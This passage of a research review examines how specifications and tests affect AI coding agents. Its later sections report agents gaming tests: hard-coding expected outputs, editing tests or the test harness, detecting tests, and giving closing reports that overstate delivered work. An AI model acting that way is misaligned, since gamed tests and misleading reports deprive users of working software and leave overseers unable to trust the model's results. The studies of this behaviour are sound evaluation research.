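Another result from the same study is more encouraging for specifications. As a check on their method, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the task descriptions in the first set. The new versions separated expected from actual behaviour, gave steps to reproduce a fault, and added a precise specification for new features. Without any instruction file, GPT-5.2 then solved 70.8% of the tasks, up from 57.0%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder solved 46.9%, up from 30.3%.

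These gains are probably larger than a person could achieve before the work begins, because the model that rewrote the descriptions was given the correct solution. The researchers told it not to reveal the solution, and they found no leaks when they inspected the descriptions for the second set, but it could still use the solution to choose which details to include. They also told it to include the exact wording of any new messages to users, which helps an agent when the tests check for that wording.

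Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no benefit from instruction files. Claude Code and Codex attempted 17 real tasks from three Python projects, in 288 scored runs. Claude Code solved 53% without a file and 56% with one, while Codex solved 59% without and 57% with. The experiment was small enough to miss even a large effect, as Khatri estimates it had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points.

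Khatri also examined four tasks that agents had nearly solved, and attributes the failures to a lack of skill, not a lack of knowledge about the project. Two of the failures could also be explained by requirements that were not stated clearly. One task required a program to renew its login before it expired, but the agent made it try again after a failure. In another, the agent knew a rule about which inputs to reject but applied it wrongly, and Khatri lists the gap as "exact behavioral specification". A general file about the project would not have contained either requirement, but a good description of the task might have.

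### When a detail misleads

Even detail about the task does not always help. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) deleted one constraint at a time from programming problems and gave ten models the original and altered versions. On HumanEval, whose 164 problems have very short descriptions, the average share of problems solved fell by 11.8 percentage points after a deletion. The scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini, the strongest models in the study, each fell by 9.7 points. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems come from programming contests and include long descriptions, limits and worked examples, the average fell by 0.9 points.

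After a deletion, each model failed about 39 of the LiveCodeBench problems it had solved before but solved about 29 it had failed, so the average change was small. In one problem, the program must find the length of the shortest journey along a network of roads that visits every city. The correct method is to double the total length of the roads and subtract the longest route between two cities. One model subtracted the longest single road instead and answered 14 when the right answer was 11. When the researchers deleted the line giving the range of possible road lengths, the model used the correct method.

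Akli and colleagues think that such lines can steer a model toward a familiar solution to a different problem. They describe their study as exploratory, and chance may explain some of the changes, because each model produced only one program per prompt. Any small rewording might have changed the result on a borderline problem.

The deleted lines also differed in importance. On 27 contest problems, at least two models improved after a deletion, and in 20 of these the researchers had removed a range of values or a limit on size. Such a line gives the allowed size of the input and usually has little effect on the right answer. By contrast, one HumanEval problem was to write a function that inserts a number "between every two consecutive elements" of a list. After the deletion, the description said only to insert the number into the list, which is a different task. Models could still infer the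 original rule, but only from the worked example.

The findings therefore support removing details that don't affect the result, but not leaving out requirements. They also support including some examples alongside the rules, so that each can fill gaps in the other. Most of the ten models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

### Thinking before coding

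A model that writes a specification before its code also spends longer on the problem. *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (InfoQ, 2026) describes experiments in which N. Garg separated the effect of the specification from that of the extra thinking. Two strong models worked on ten kinds of easy task, each requiring a single function, under three different instructions. When the models wrote the code straight away, 59% of the programs passed. When they wrote a specification first, 92% passed. When they reasoned about edge cases first but wrote no specification, 95% passed. The difference between the last two figures is not statistically significant, so on these tasks writing a specification had no measurable benefit beyond that of thinking first.

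Garg also tried a harder task, a banking service with 20 invariants, including one that a transfer must never create or destroy money. A weak model passed 23.8% of the checks when it wrote the code directly, and the same when a single prompt told it to write a specification and then the code. When it wrote the specification in one step and built from it in a separate step, it passed 45%. This might mean that a specification works better as a finished document than as a preamble. But there were only four runs (p ≈ 0.18), and the two-step method gave the model a second pass at the problem, which could have helped by itself. A strong model, which already did well on the task, gained only about two points from specifying first.

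In these experiments the model wrote its own specification. It could work out the consequences of information it already had, but it could not find out what the bank wanted. The close match between the results of reasoning and specifying is therefore weaker evidence about specifications written by people, who may have information that the model lacks.

Garg's other experiment tested whether a specification helps reviewers check code. Five experienced reviewers each read the code of two banking services, one with an approved specification and one with only a list of the available operations. The services contained 11 and 10 known departures from the specification. Reviewers found about the same share of the departures with the specification (52.5%) as without it (51.8%), but took 48 minutes with it and 27 without.

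Reviewers linked 81% of their findings to a particular requirement when they had the specification, and necessarily none when they didn't. This matters in practice because reviewers without a specification kept noting that they could not tell whether the behaviour was intended, and a developer who receives such a comment has to find out before changing anything. Ninety reviews by language models followed the same pattern. The trial gives no sign that a specification makes faults easier to spot by reading, though with five people and two services it could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

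### Early statement, extra thought or particular content

The experiments provide the least evidence about timing. Nearly all of them compare a specification written before the code with no specification, so the benefit could come from having one at any stage. To isolate timing, researchers would have to give half the agents the full requirements at the start and the other half the same requirements after a first draft, with the same time and number of attempts. The recovery of Onagh and Nayebi's light-template group suggests that late requirements can also provide much of the benefit, at least for a program that takes an hour to write. Late requirements may cause more rework in a large system, where other code already depends on the first draft.

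Garg's control shows that extra thought helps on easy tasks, and extra thought may also explain part of the gain from the full template. For a task whose requirements follow from its description, an instruction to consider edge cases may be as good as a specification and much quicker to write.

The best-supported explanation is that the remaining benefit comes from information specific to the task. In the ETH Zurich study, fuller task descriptions raised success, but general instructions about the project did not. Dhuri's constraints removed defects when the task descriptions had omitted those constraints, but did not help once the descriptions were precise and the models stronger. A constraint that did not fit the task made one agent's programs worse.

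Reasoning can't supply a missing fact that depends on somebody's choice. A model that reasons carefully about the meeting function will find that the function needs working hours. It may choose 9:00 to 17:00, which is sensible but wrong for an office that opens at 7:30. The most useful lines in a specification are therefore those that settle choices the agent would otherwise have to guess, and those that state invariants and prohibitions for every case. A person with little time to write should focus on these and let the agent work out what follows from them.

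## Experiments on writing tests before code

Like a line in a specification, a test can settle a choice, but an agent can also run the test. Wilson likens test-driven development to backward design. The programmer writes a small test, watches it fail, writes enough code to make it pass, tidies the code and starts again, ideally every five to ten minutes.

Writing tests before code might produce better programs for any of three reasons. Having tests may help, no matter when they are written. Writing them early may itself help. Deriving tests from the requirements instead of from the finished code may also help. Many experiments change more than one of these factors at once.

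### Human programmers

*A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016) studied 39 professional programmers at a security company and an online entertainment company. In five-day workshops, the programmers wrote software to steer a vehicle around a grid, keep score at bowling and recommend concerts. In some sessions they had to write each test before the code, and in others just after it. A tool in their editors recorded what they did, so the researchers could calculate how many of each person's work cycles began with a test. The researchers measured quality by the share of their own acceptance checks that a program passed, counting only the features the programmer had attempted.

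Whether programmers wrote the test or the code first made no detectable difference to quality or productivity. Across 82 pieces of work, testing first had a correlation of 0.12 with quality and 0.03 with productivity, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Programmers who worked in shorter, steadier cycles tended to write better code, whichever they wrote first.

On average, the programmers wrote tests first in only about a third of their cycles, so the data include few people who did it consistently. The researchers also gave the programmers fixed requirements at the start, so writing a test early could hardly reveal a missing one. Fucci and colleagues think early tests may have that benefit in real projects. In backward design terms, their result applies to work whose stage 1 is already complete.

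They also summarise three reviews of between 27 and 41 studies each. All three found that test-driven development improved quality somewhat, but they differ on how reliable that improvement is. One found a weaker effect in the most rigorous studies, while another found a benefit only in the rigorous ones. The third, by Rafique and Misic, found a small advantage over the waterfall process, in which programmers finish one long phase before starting the next. But in academic studies, test-driven programmers did worse than programmers who worked in small steps and tested afterwards. This also suggests that working in small steps matters more than writing the tests first.

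### Supplying tests, or asking for them

Early experiments with language models were mostly about whether tests help at all. Mathews and Nagappan (2024) built TGen, which starts with some tests, generates code and revises it until the tests pass. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (Rosa, Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues, 2026) reports that this made the code more accurate. In TiCoder, by Fakhoury and colleagues (2024), the model proposes tests to clarify what the user wants, and the user confirms them before the model writes any code. *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that five such exchanges raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 46 percentage points. Much of that gain probably came from the user's answers, which supplied details missing from the original description.

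Liang and colleagues had agents build 20 web applications. Every agent received the acceptance tests before it started, but only some had a testing program that operated the finished site in a browser and reported failures. The comparison therefore measures the value of running tests and making repairs, not of receiving the tests first. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average score rose from 67.8% to between 83.2% and 91.5%, depending on how the agent used the tests. The final score used the same criteria the agents had worked towards, so some of the gain may reflect fitting the site to those criteria.

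An unreliable tester removed the benefit. When the weaker model Qwen3.5 both built and tested the sites, scores changed by between −4.4 and +4.8 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Qwen3.5 often failed to click a button through its own mistake, then reported that the site was broken. When Qwen3.5 built the sites but Sonnet tested them, scores rose by 6.8 to 9.4 points, and the share of features that the process abandoned fell from 49% to 12%.

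Agents that write their own tests seem to gain less, at least when they repair existing software. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. GPT-5.2 normally wrote a new test file for only 12 of the issues. When the researchers told it to write one every time, it did so for another 466 issues but still solved 359 in total, with 27 newly solved issues offset by 27 newly failed ones.

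The researchers also told two models that usually wrote tests to stop writing them. Kimi K2 Thinking then solved 13 fewer issues and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the results don't rule out a modest loss. Kimi also read about half as much text, which made it much cheaper to run. All these agents could still run the projects' existing tests, so the experiment doesn't show that they could work without tests.

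The contents of the new test files help explain the weak effect. For all five models that wrote enough of these files to analyse, the files contained more print statements than assertions, which compare a value with an expected one. Printing a value can help an agent find a fault, but the agent still has to decide whether the value is right. Many of these files were therefore closer to exploration than to the acceptable evidence that backward design requires in stage 2.

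### Agents told to test first

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tested Qwen3-Coder 30B, compressed to run on consumer hardware, on 100 SWE-bench issues. With ordinary instructions, the model solved 31 issues but broke 562 tests that had passed before, or 6.08% of those checked. With instructions to write tests first, it also solved 31 issues but broke 799 tests, or 9.94%. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long test-first instructions displaced useful information about the project and encouraged the agent to attempt larger changes.

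However, a few issues account for the whole difference. On one, the test-first agent broke all 352 tests and the ordinary agent broke 4. On another, the ordinary agent broke all 322 and the test-first agent broke 4. On two more, the test-first agent broke a total of 251 tests, while the ordinary agent submitted no change and so broke none. Without the five issues that the paper lists as severe, the test-first agent broke 112 tests and the ordinary agent 156. The number of changes that broke at least one test was almost the same, at 25 and 26. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the instruction helped or hurt.

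Checking that a test fails without the code is one part of test-driven development that does seem to help agents, even when the check comes after the code is written. Programmers usually make this check before they write the code, because a test that passes with or without the code is no evidence that the code works. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that made it afterwards, running each of the agent's tests with and without the agent's repair and giving no credit to tests that passed both times. With this check and some others, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 52.8% of the 500 issues, compared with 46.8% when it simply made eight attempts at each. Without this check, the figure fell to 47.4%.

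A test that can fail may still check for the wrong behaviour. Before further training, only 23.5% of the repairs that passed the model's own tests were correct. Its typical test contained no assertions, which was a bigger problem than late testing. Late testing was probably not the cause, because in 94% of its runs the model had reproduced the reported fault before editing anything. Mohsin and colleagues then trained the model, partly by rewarding tests that rejected programs known to be wrong. After this training, its typical test contained 11 assertions, and 41.7% of the repairs that passed its tests were correct.

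### How a test inherits a mistake

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but an agent writes code that gives it only to orders above £50. When asked to test the code, the agent reads it, sees that £50 is the boundary, concludes that a £50 order incurs a delivery charge, and records this as the expected result. The test passes. If a programmer later corrects the code, the test will fail and make the correction look like a fault. A tester who had read only the offer would have expected free delivery, and their test would have failed on the original code.

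Language models do make this mistake. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a model became worse at recognising correct tests when the code beside them was faulty. It rejected one correct test on the grounds that the function "is expected to return -2", which was what the faulty code returned. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that the usual ways of judging generated tests don't catch this problem. People commonly check whether the tests pass and whether they run the changed code, and a test that repeats the code's mistake does both.

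Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared tests written before and after code, using five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models wrote many programs for small tasks, and the researchers kept faulty ones, preferring faults that few of the reference tests exposed. Tests that the models wrote before any code detected 25% of these faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

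The experiment can't separate the effect of testing first from the effect of seeing the code, because the model that wrote the later tests already had the faulty code in its context. Even the early tests missed three-quarters of the faults. Mistakes in the code could not have influenced those tests, but the models may have misread some tasks in the same way when writing both the tests and the code.

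### Tests derived from the specification

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, separated when tests are written from whether their writer sees the code. In their main experiment, a model wrote a small Python function from a short request, called a ticket. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the function, so the tests came after the code but could not copy its mistakes. Failed tests led to a repair, and a hidden set of handwritten tests checked the final program.

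The task in one ticket was to write a function that keeps a number between a lower and an upper limit. The models usually handled ordinary numbers correctly. But when the lower limit was 10 and the upper limit was 0, a typical program returned 10. The specification required an error, but the ticket did not mention this case.

The baseline tester received only the ticket but was instructed to test invalid inputs, error conditions and boundary values. The other main tester received the ticket along with the specification, written as four or five rules, and wrote one test for each rule. Both wrote the same number of tests. Two models each attempted eight tasks three times, producing 48 programs, 30 of them faulty.

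| What the tester received | Faulty programs caught, out of 30 | Programs correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| No tester | – | 38% |
| Ticket only | 0 | 38% |
| Ticket only, twice as many tests | 3 | 42% |
| Ticket, with an instruction to plan the tests first | 2 | – |
| Ticket, with an instruction to test edge cases (the baseline) | 18 | 60% |
| Ticket and specification as a paragraph | 27 | – |
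| Ticket and specification as a list of rules | 30 | 100% |

The researchers then added a third model, Claude Opus 4.8, and allowed the baseline a second round of repairs. For each of the three models, 62% of the baseline's programs ended up correct, compared with 100% for the tester with the rules, a gap of 38 percentage points. When models from OpenAI and Google did all the work instead, the gaps were 28 and 19 points.

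The list gave the tester both more information than the baseline had and a ready-made plan for covering the task. The plan and paragraph rows come from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to find out which ones matter. The tester caught only 2 faulty programs with a plan but no specification, and 27 with the specification but no plan, so the specification's content mattered far more than its layout. The three misses all involved dividing a sum of money. The tester had the relevant rule but did not choose an input that triggered the fault.

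Comparing 27 with 2 somewhat overstates the specification's effect, because the specification mentioned invalid inputs and the tester that planned was not told to try them. The baseline was told to try them and caught 18, so the difference between 18 and 27 is a fairer estimate of what the specification added.

Another tester saw only the ticket but checked general properties, much like invariants, on large numbers of random inputs. It caught 28 of the 30 faulty programs, but 2 of its 15 sets of tests rejected a correct program because the tester had decided that "IIII" was not a valid Roman numeral, although the specification allowed it. Checking many inputs can make up for a missing specification when the aim is to find faults, but the tester may invent requirements.

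### False alarms and the limits of the tasks

Haeri and Ghelichi report that, on three further tasks, the baseline's tests wrongly rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests based on the rules never did. All the baseline's errors involved a single input in a task that converted a column number into a spreadsheet's letters, so that 1 becomes A. On each of three attempts, the baseline tester expected column 0 to cause an error, but the researchers' own solution returned an empty string. The specification mentioned only positive numbers, so either answer was reasonable. In a later experiment, the researchers used eight functions from Python's standard library to define correct behavior. The baseline's tests rejected correct code 68% of the time, while tests based on the specification never did. This is better evidence that testers without a specification guess wrongly.

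The main tasks also favoured the specification, because the researchers wrote them and deliberately left edge cases out of the tickets. Neither the model writing the code nor the baseline tester could know, for example, whether reversed limits should cause an error or be swapped. The experiment therefore partly shows that a tester who has the missing information can find the faults that its absence caused.

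Haeri and Ghelichi answer that the hidden tests went beyond the rules, and that tests based on the specification missed 3 of 12 faulty programs on four new tasks. One rule required a size of at least 1. The tester tried 0, which produced an error as it should, and so missed a fault that appeared only at −1. These misses show that the rules did not simply repeat the hidden tests, but the tester with the rules still knew more than the baseline. On functions from two public language-processing libraries that the researchers had not written, tests based on a specification caught 90% of the faulty versions, compared with 40% for the baseline.

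The advantage disappeared on tasks whose descriptions left little out. The 45 valid programs written for eight algorithmic tasks had no faults to catch, and there was also no advantage on a public set of well-specified problems. The specification helped on nine of the 18 tasks with incomplete tickets and made no difference on the other nine.

A poor specification weakened the tests. When the researchers deleted the rules about invalid inputs, the tester caught only 6 of the 30 faulty programs it had caught before. When they instead added a false rule that matched the faulty behavior, the tester still caught all 30 because the specification also contained the correct rule. However, 15 of its 87 tests expected wrong answers.

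In the main comparison, the model that wrote the code was not given the rules. Someone who has written such rules would normally give them to the coding agent as well, and the experiments with specification templates suggest that this would prevent some of the faults. The comparison therefore does not show how much the tests would add for an agent that already had the rules.

### Order or independence?

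The testers who wrote the best tests in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment and the better tests in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment had not seen the code, even though the tests came after the code in the first experiment and before it in the second. Independence from the code, rather than the order of writing, therefore explains both results.

A simple argument also supports this conclusion. A language model in a new session has only its training and its context to work from. Given the same specification and no access to the code, it will write the same tests before the code exists as after, apart from random variation. The order can therefore change its tests only by changing what is in its context. A human programmer, by contrast, will remember code they wrote a few days earlier.

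Order can matter in other ways. An agent can aim at a test while writing the code only if the test already exists, although later repairs may achieve the same result. Writing an expected result can also reveal a choice that nobody has made. For example, someone writing a test for a £5 discount code on a £52 order has to decide whether the order still qualifies for free delivery. Deciding this before the agent builds the checkout may save work, but none of these experiments measured that saving. Rosa and colleagues have designed a study in which developers write a specification, then refine tests, then have a model generate the code, much like the three stages of backward design. Every participant will follow the same order, so the study won't show whether a different order would work as well.

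A tester that works independently of the code also needs to know enough about what the program is supposed to do. The tester that planned its tests from the ticket never saw the code, but it knew too little about the program's intended behavior. In *REAgent* (2026), tests based on a structured account of the requirements were correct 23% to 46% of the time on average, compared with 13% for tests generated without that guidance. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), which examined ten real faults in a Java library, tests based on a written requirement agreed with it more closely than with the existing program. But the researchers had worked out each requirement from the eventual correction, so the requirements were probably clearer than those most developers have.

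A model can't derive a test for something that the requirements leave out. Liang and colleagues had a model write acceptance tests from short descriptions of 101 web applications. The tests covered 575 of the 647 criteria that people had written for the same applications. Many of the other 72 concerned details missing from the descriptions, such as confirmation messages and the order of items in a list.

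The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from testers who know what the person wants and have not seen the code. Writing the tests first is a convenient way to keep the tests independent of the code, as long as the agent doesn't later rewrite them to match its program. If the code already exists, a developer can give the specification alone to a model in a new session, ask it for tests, and check that each test fails when the relevant code is missing. The developer still has to review the expected results, especially where the specification left the model to guess.

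## Experiments on agents that can run the tests while they work

An agent that can run the tests while it works soon finds out which behaviours it has missed and which ones count towards its score. To tell whether a high score reflects good work, researchers let agents work with one set of checks and then judge the results another way.

### A library that the tests did not reach

Ma and colleagues had agents rebuild a web page table that lets users select rows and sort and resize columns. Microsoft publishes the table for React, a toolkit for building web pages, and the agents had to reproduce it in Angular, a rival toolkit. Microsoft's code served as the specification, so agents could look up how the table should behave. The task description required a library of separate, reusable parts that other developers could build into their own sites, and it expressly ruled out a single large demonstration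 program.

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each attempted the task nine times in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. In three of each model's attempts, the agent had no access to the researchers' 222 tests. In the other six, it could run them without limit but saw only their names and whether each one passed. In three of those six, the instructions included a warning to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal".

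| Access to the tests | Agent | Tests passed, out of 222 | Library parts unused or missing, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Yes, with the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Yes, with the warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Yes, without the warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
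| Yes, without the warning | GPT-5.5 | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Of the 12 runs with access to the tests, 11 scored 221 or 222. In the other run, GPT-5.5 looked up how the test command worked, never ran the tests, and stopped after about nine minutes. The tests seem to have helped partly by getting the agents to work longer. Claude spent 17 to 27 minutes on each run without the tests and 65 to 221 minutes with them.

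The agents without tests delivered genuine libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. They wrote small tests of their own, but none operated the table in a browser as a user would.

The last column of the table comes from an audit of the code. A library does nothing visible until a program uses it, so the 222 tests ran against a demonstration app that each agent built. Ma and colleagues looked at the four parts of the library that track the selected rows, the sorted column, the column widths and the position of the keyboard focus. For each part, they checked whether the library contained working code and whether the demonstration app called it. In 12 cases the library had the code, but the app used its own copy instead. In another eight, the behaviour existed only in the app. At least one of these faults appeared in seven of the 12 runs with tests.

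The researchers then confirmed the audit by disabling library code and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, they replaced the library's function for changing column widths with one that did nothing, and all 29 column-width tests still passed. The same change to a Claude library that the app did use made 12 of the 29 fail. The tests also still passed when the researchers disabled the other parts that the audit had classed as unused, 12 in all. Disabling each of three parts classed as used made between 7 and 15 tests fail.

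The agents' closing messages did not indicate this. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported that it had implemented reusable table parts, sorting, selection and resizing, and that 222 tests passed, but it had delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library. Unless somebody read the code, a customer who trusted the score and the message would have discovered the problem only when they tried to use the table in another site.

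Visible tests did not always have this effect. In four of its six runs with tests, Claude scored 222 and also delivered a library that the app used throughout, which is better than any run without tests achieved. Those four runs still lacked the file needed to publish the library and a set of its own tests, both of which all of Claude's no-test runs had included. The experiment shows that agents can lose the requested library while passing the tests, but with one task and three runs of each kind per agent, it cannot show how often this happens elsewhere.

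### Would a separate app have closed the gap?

The table tests fail both parts of Wiggins's two-question test. An agent could pass them without reaching the goal, because the tests didn't require the app to use the library. An agent could also fail them despite reaching the goal. The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 produced a real library but no app, so the tests had nothing to operate until the researchers wrote an app for it. They had to do the same for all six libraries from the runs without tests.

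Ma and colleagues reply that developers normally test a component library through an app, as Microsoft does with the original React version. They blame the agents rather than the experiment for the failure, because an experienced engineer would know that the app is there to exercise the library. That is fair, especially since the task description asked for reusable parts, but it doesn't make the tests good evidence that a reusable library exists. The tests had to run through some app, but the agent being judged did not have to write that app.

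The researchers judged the no-test runs with their own apps, which left selection, sorting and the storage of column widths to each agent's library. If they had judged the other runs this way, the eight missing parts would have failed because the app would have had nothing to call. The 12 unused parts might have passed or failed, since the tests had never exercised them.

Writing an app for each library afterwards is laborious and can introduce mistakes. The agents had organised their libraries differently, so the six apps ranged from 1,240 to 3,392 lines. One app included some keyboard navigation that its library lacked, which raised the library's score from 148 to 170 until the researchers noticed and removed it.

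An easier method would be to specify how other programs will call the library, and write one app in advance that calls it that way. The task description already did this for visible parts such as rows and cells, but left the agents to design the code behind selection and sorting. If the specification covered those too, the agent could even have the app from the start, since it could hardly pass without building a working library. The app still wouldn't check whether anyone could install or understand the library. Another option is to disable the library and see whether the tests fail, which works however the agent has organised its code.

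### Visible features and hidden combinations

The table tests missed where the agent had put the behaviour. Tests can also miss behaviour itself, most often when they cover features one at a time but people use those features together. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 tasks in which an agent builds a whole program from a specification. (Hamblin and colleagues published a different benchmark with the same name in the same month.) The tasks range in size from a reader for a common data format, which takes about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own solution, to the core of an operating system, which takes about 110,000.

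Agents work with a set of visible tests, most of which check a single feature. When they finish, the researchers run hidden tests that mostly combine the same features. The researchers' solution passes both sets, so no conflict between the tests prevents a perfect score. They define the gap as

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

One task is to build a database. An agent's database could join two tables, group records and filter the groups. It passed all the visible tests, each of which needed only one of these operations. A hidden test combined them by asking it to join employees with departments, group the result by department and keep only some of the groups. This failed because the grouping code could not find the columns that the joining code had added. The database passed 35% of the hidden tests, 65 percentage points below its score on the visible tests.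 The task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine points.

Almost all agents passed nearly every visible test, but their gaps varied widely and tended to grow with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the researchers' solution. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

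Zhao and colleagues compared models including GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several from Chinese developers, and ranked them by their scores on MMLU, an exam of general knowledge. Weaker models did almost as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the hidden ones. Even the strongest scored lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. For Claude Code running Opus 4.6, the gap averaged between 43 and 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts.

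### Gaming or incompetence?

Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, a term in AI research for scoring well on a metric without doing what the metric is meant to encourage. Much of their own evidence points to incompetence rather than the gaming of tests that the term suggests.

The gap was largest among weaker models, which makes sense if combining features is difficult and weaker models are worse at it. Deliberate cheating, if it were the main cause, would not obviously produce that pattern. When the researchers examined the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. Much more often, features worked only in isolation or special cases had been neglected. In the case of the database, they say the agent was not cheating deliberately.

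As with audit tests in schools, the hidden tests may simply be harder than the visible ones. Programs that the same agents wrote without the visible tests would help measure this, but SpecBench includes none.

For comparison, Zhao and colleagues ran SpecBench's C compiler tests on a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for another project. That project had not used SpecBench's tests, so the compiler could not have been fitted to them. It still passed 97.8% of the visible tests and only 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs that it should have rejected. Such programs make up 61 of the 299 hidden tests but none of the visible ones, so some of the gap comes from this difference in what the tests cover.

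Agents that worked against SpecBench's visible compiler tests had a median gap of 55 points in one set of runs. The difference from the other compiler might mean that aiming at those tests did harm. The other compiler may also have been a better program, since it had 186,000 lines, a much larger test suite and a person supervising.

A few agents did cheat. In one compiler run, GPT-5.2-Codex wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it stored the expected results of the visible tests and returned them instead of compiling anything. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version had the higher visible score, so it discarded the real compiler. Choosing program B in the earlier 20-requirement calculation would be the same mistake. When software keeps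 the highest-scoring of many attempts, a single cheating attempt is enough to displace the genuine ones.

The evidence from the table library is also mixed. During one run, GPT-5.5 planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests it knew what it was leaving out. Yet it called the library complete in its closing message. Ma and colleagues think the agent may not have seen the difference between what it had built and what it described, though a deliberately misleading report would look the same.

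The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) looked at what agents do on the way to a passing result. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that training a model to pass tests makes them a worse proxy for what somebody wants. Its researchers reviewed how a model called Qwen-Turbo went about repairing real software:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Share of those attempts that passed |
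|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60% |
| Fitting the repair to the visible tests | 30% | 52% |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8% | 41% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 4% | 47% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4% | 72% |

Most of these shortcuts were associated with a lower chance of success. They may have worked badly because the team had already closed several loopholes, or the model may have turned to them when it was stuck. In the second case, incompetence would be a cause of gaming rather than an alternative to it. The figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because the team did not assign the behaviours at random.

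### Tests that only a wrong program can pass

A test that honest work cannot pass can separate gaming from ordinary failure. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the specification. If the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, the altered test might require the function to classify 7 as not prime. The researchers instructed agents to follow the specification, not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so an agent that complied would score zero.

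The researchers made two altered versions of each of 349 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified and 103 difficult problems from programming contests. One version had a single test that expected a wrong answer, and the other had two tests that contradicted each other.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the repairs with a single wrong test, but only 2.9% of the contest problems. When two tests conflicted, it passed 54% of the repairs, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. The Claude models mostly passed by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that behaved differently when it detected a test.

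Some of these passes may have resulted from misunderstandings. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop database software from using outdated names for its settings. The altered test required the software to use an old name over a new one when both were present. Claude complied, explaining that the software should remain compatible with older programs. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether Claude had misunderstood the task or was making an excuse.

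The most capable models in this experiment generally cheated more, whereas in SpecBench they had the smallest gaps. These results are compatible because making features work together and satisfying two contradictory tests both take skill. Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on the altered versions of easy repairs than of hard ones, which fits this explanation better than the idea that agents cheat because they are stuck. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 were exceptions to the trend, as they cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

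The rates come from tasks that agents cannot pass honestly, so they give little evidence of how often agents cheat when they could pass honestly. Real tasks can have the same flaw, though. Some of the real repair tasks that the Qwen Team reviewed had tests for something unrelated to the description, or tests that expected a typo in the output. The team built an AI judge to find such tasks, and it was better at recognising unclear instructions than at spotting tests that didn't match the instructions.

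### Rates for the models of 2026

Newer models cheat less often on similar tests, but their rates are not negligible. *Reward Hacking* summarises the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which is the report on the model's abilities and risks that Anthropic published with it in April 2026. On a set of impossible coding problems, the model cheated 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% when the instructions discouraged cheating. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% and 37.5% of the time, respectively.

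Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task, but is less honest under pressure than other recent models.

The latest figures come from peralice's blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), which describes a benchmark, still in development, of tasks that tempt an agent to take a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, took a shortcut in about 10% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in about 30%. Two tasks accounted for most of Fable's cases. In some of those cases, Fable described its solution using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did.

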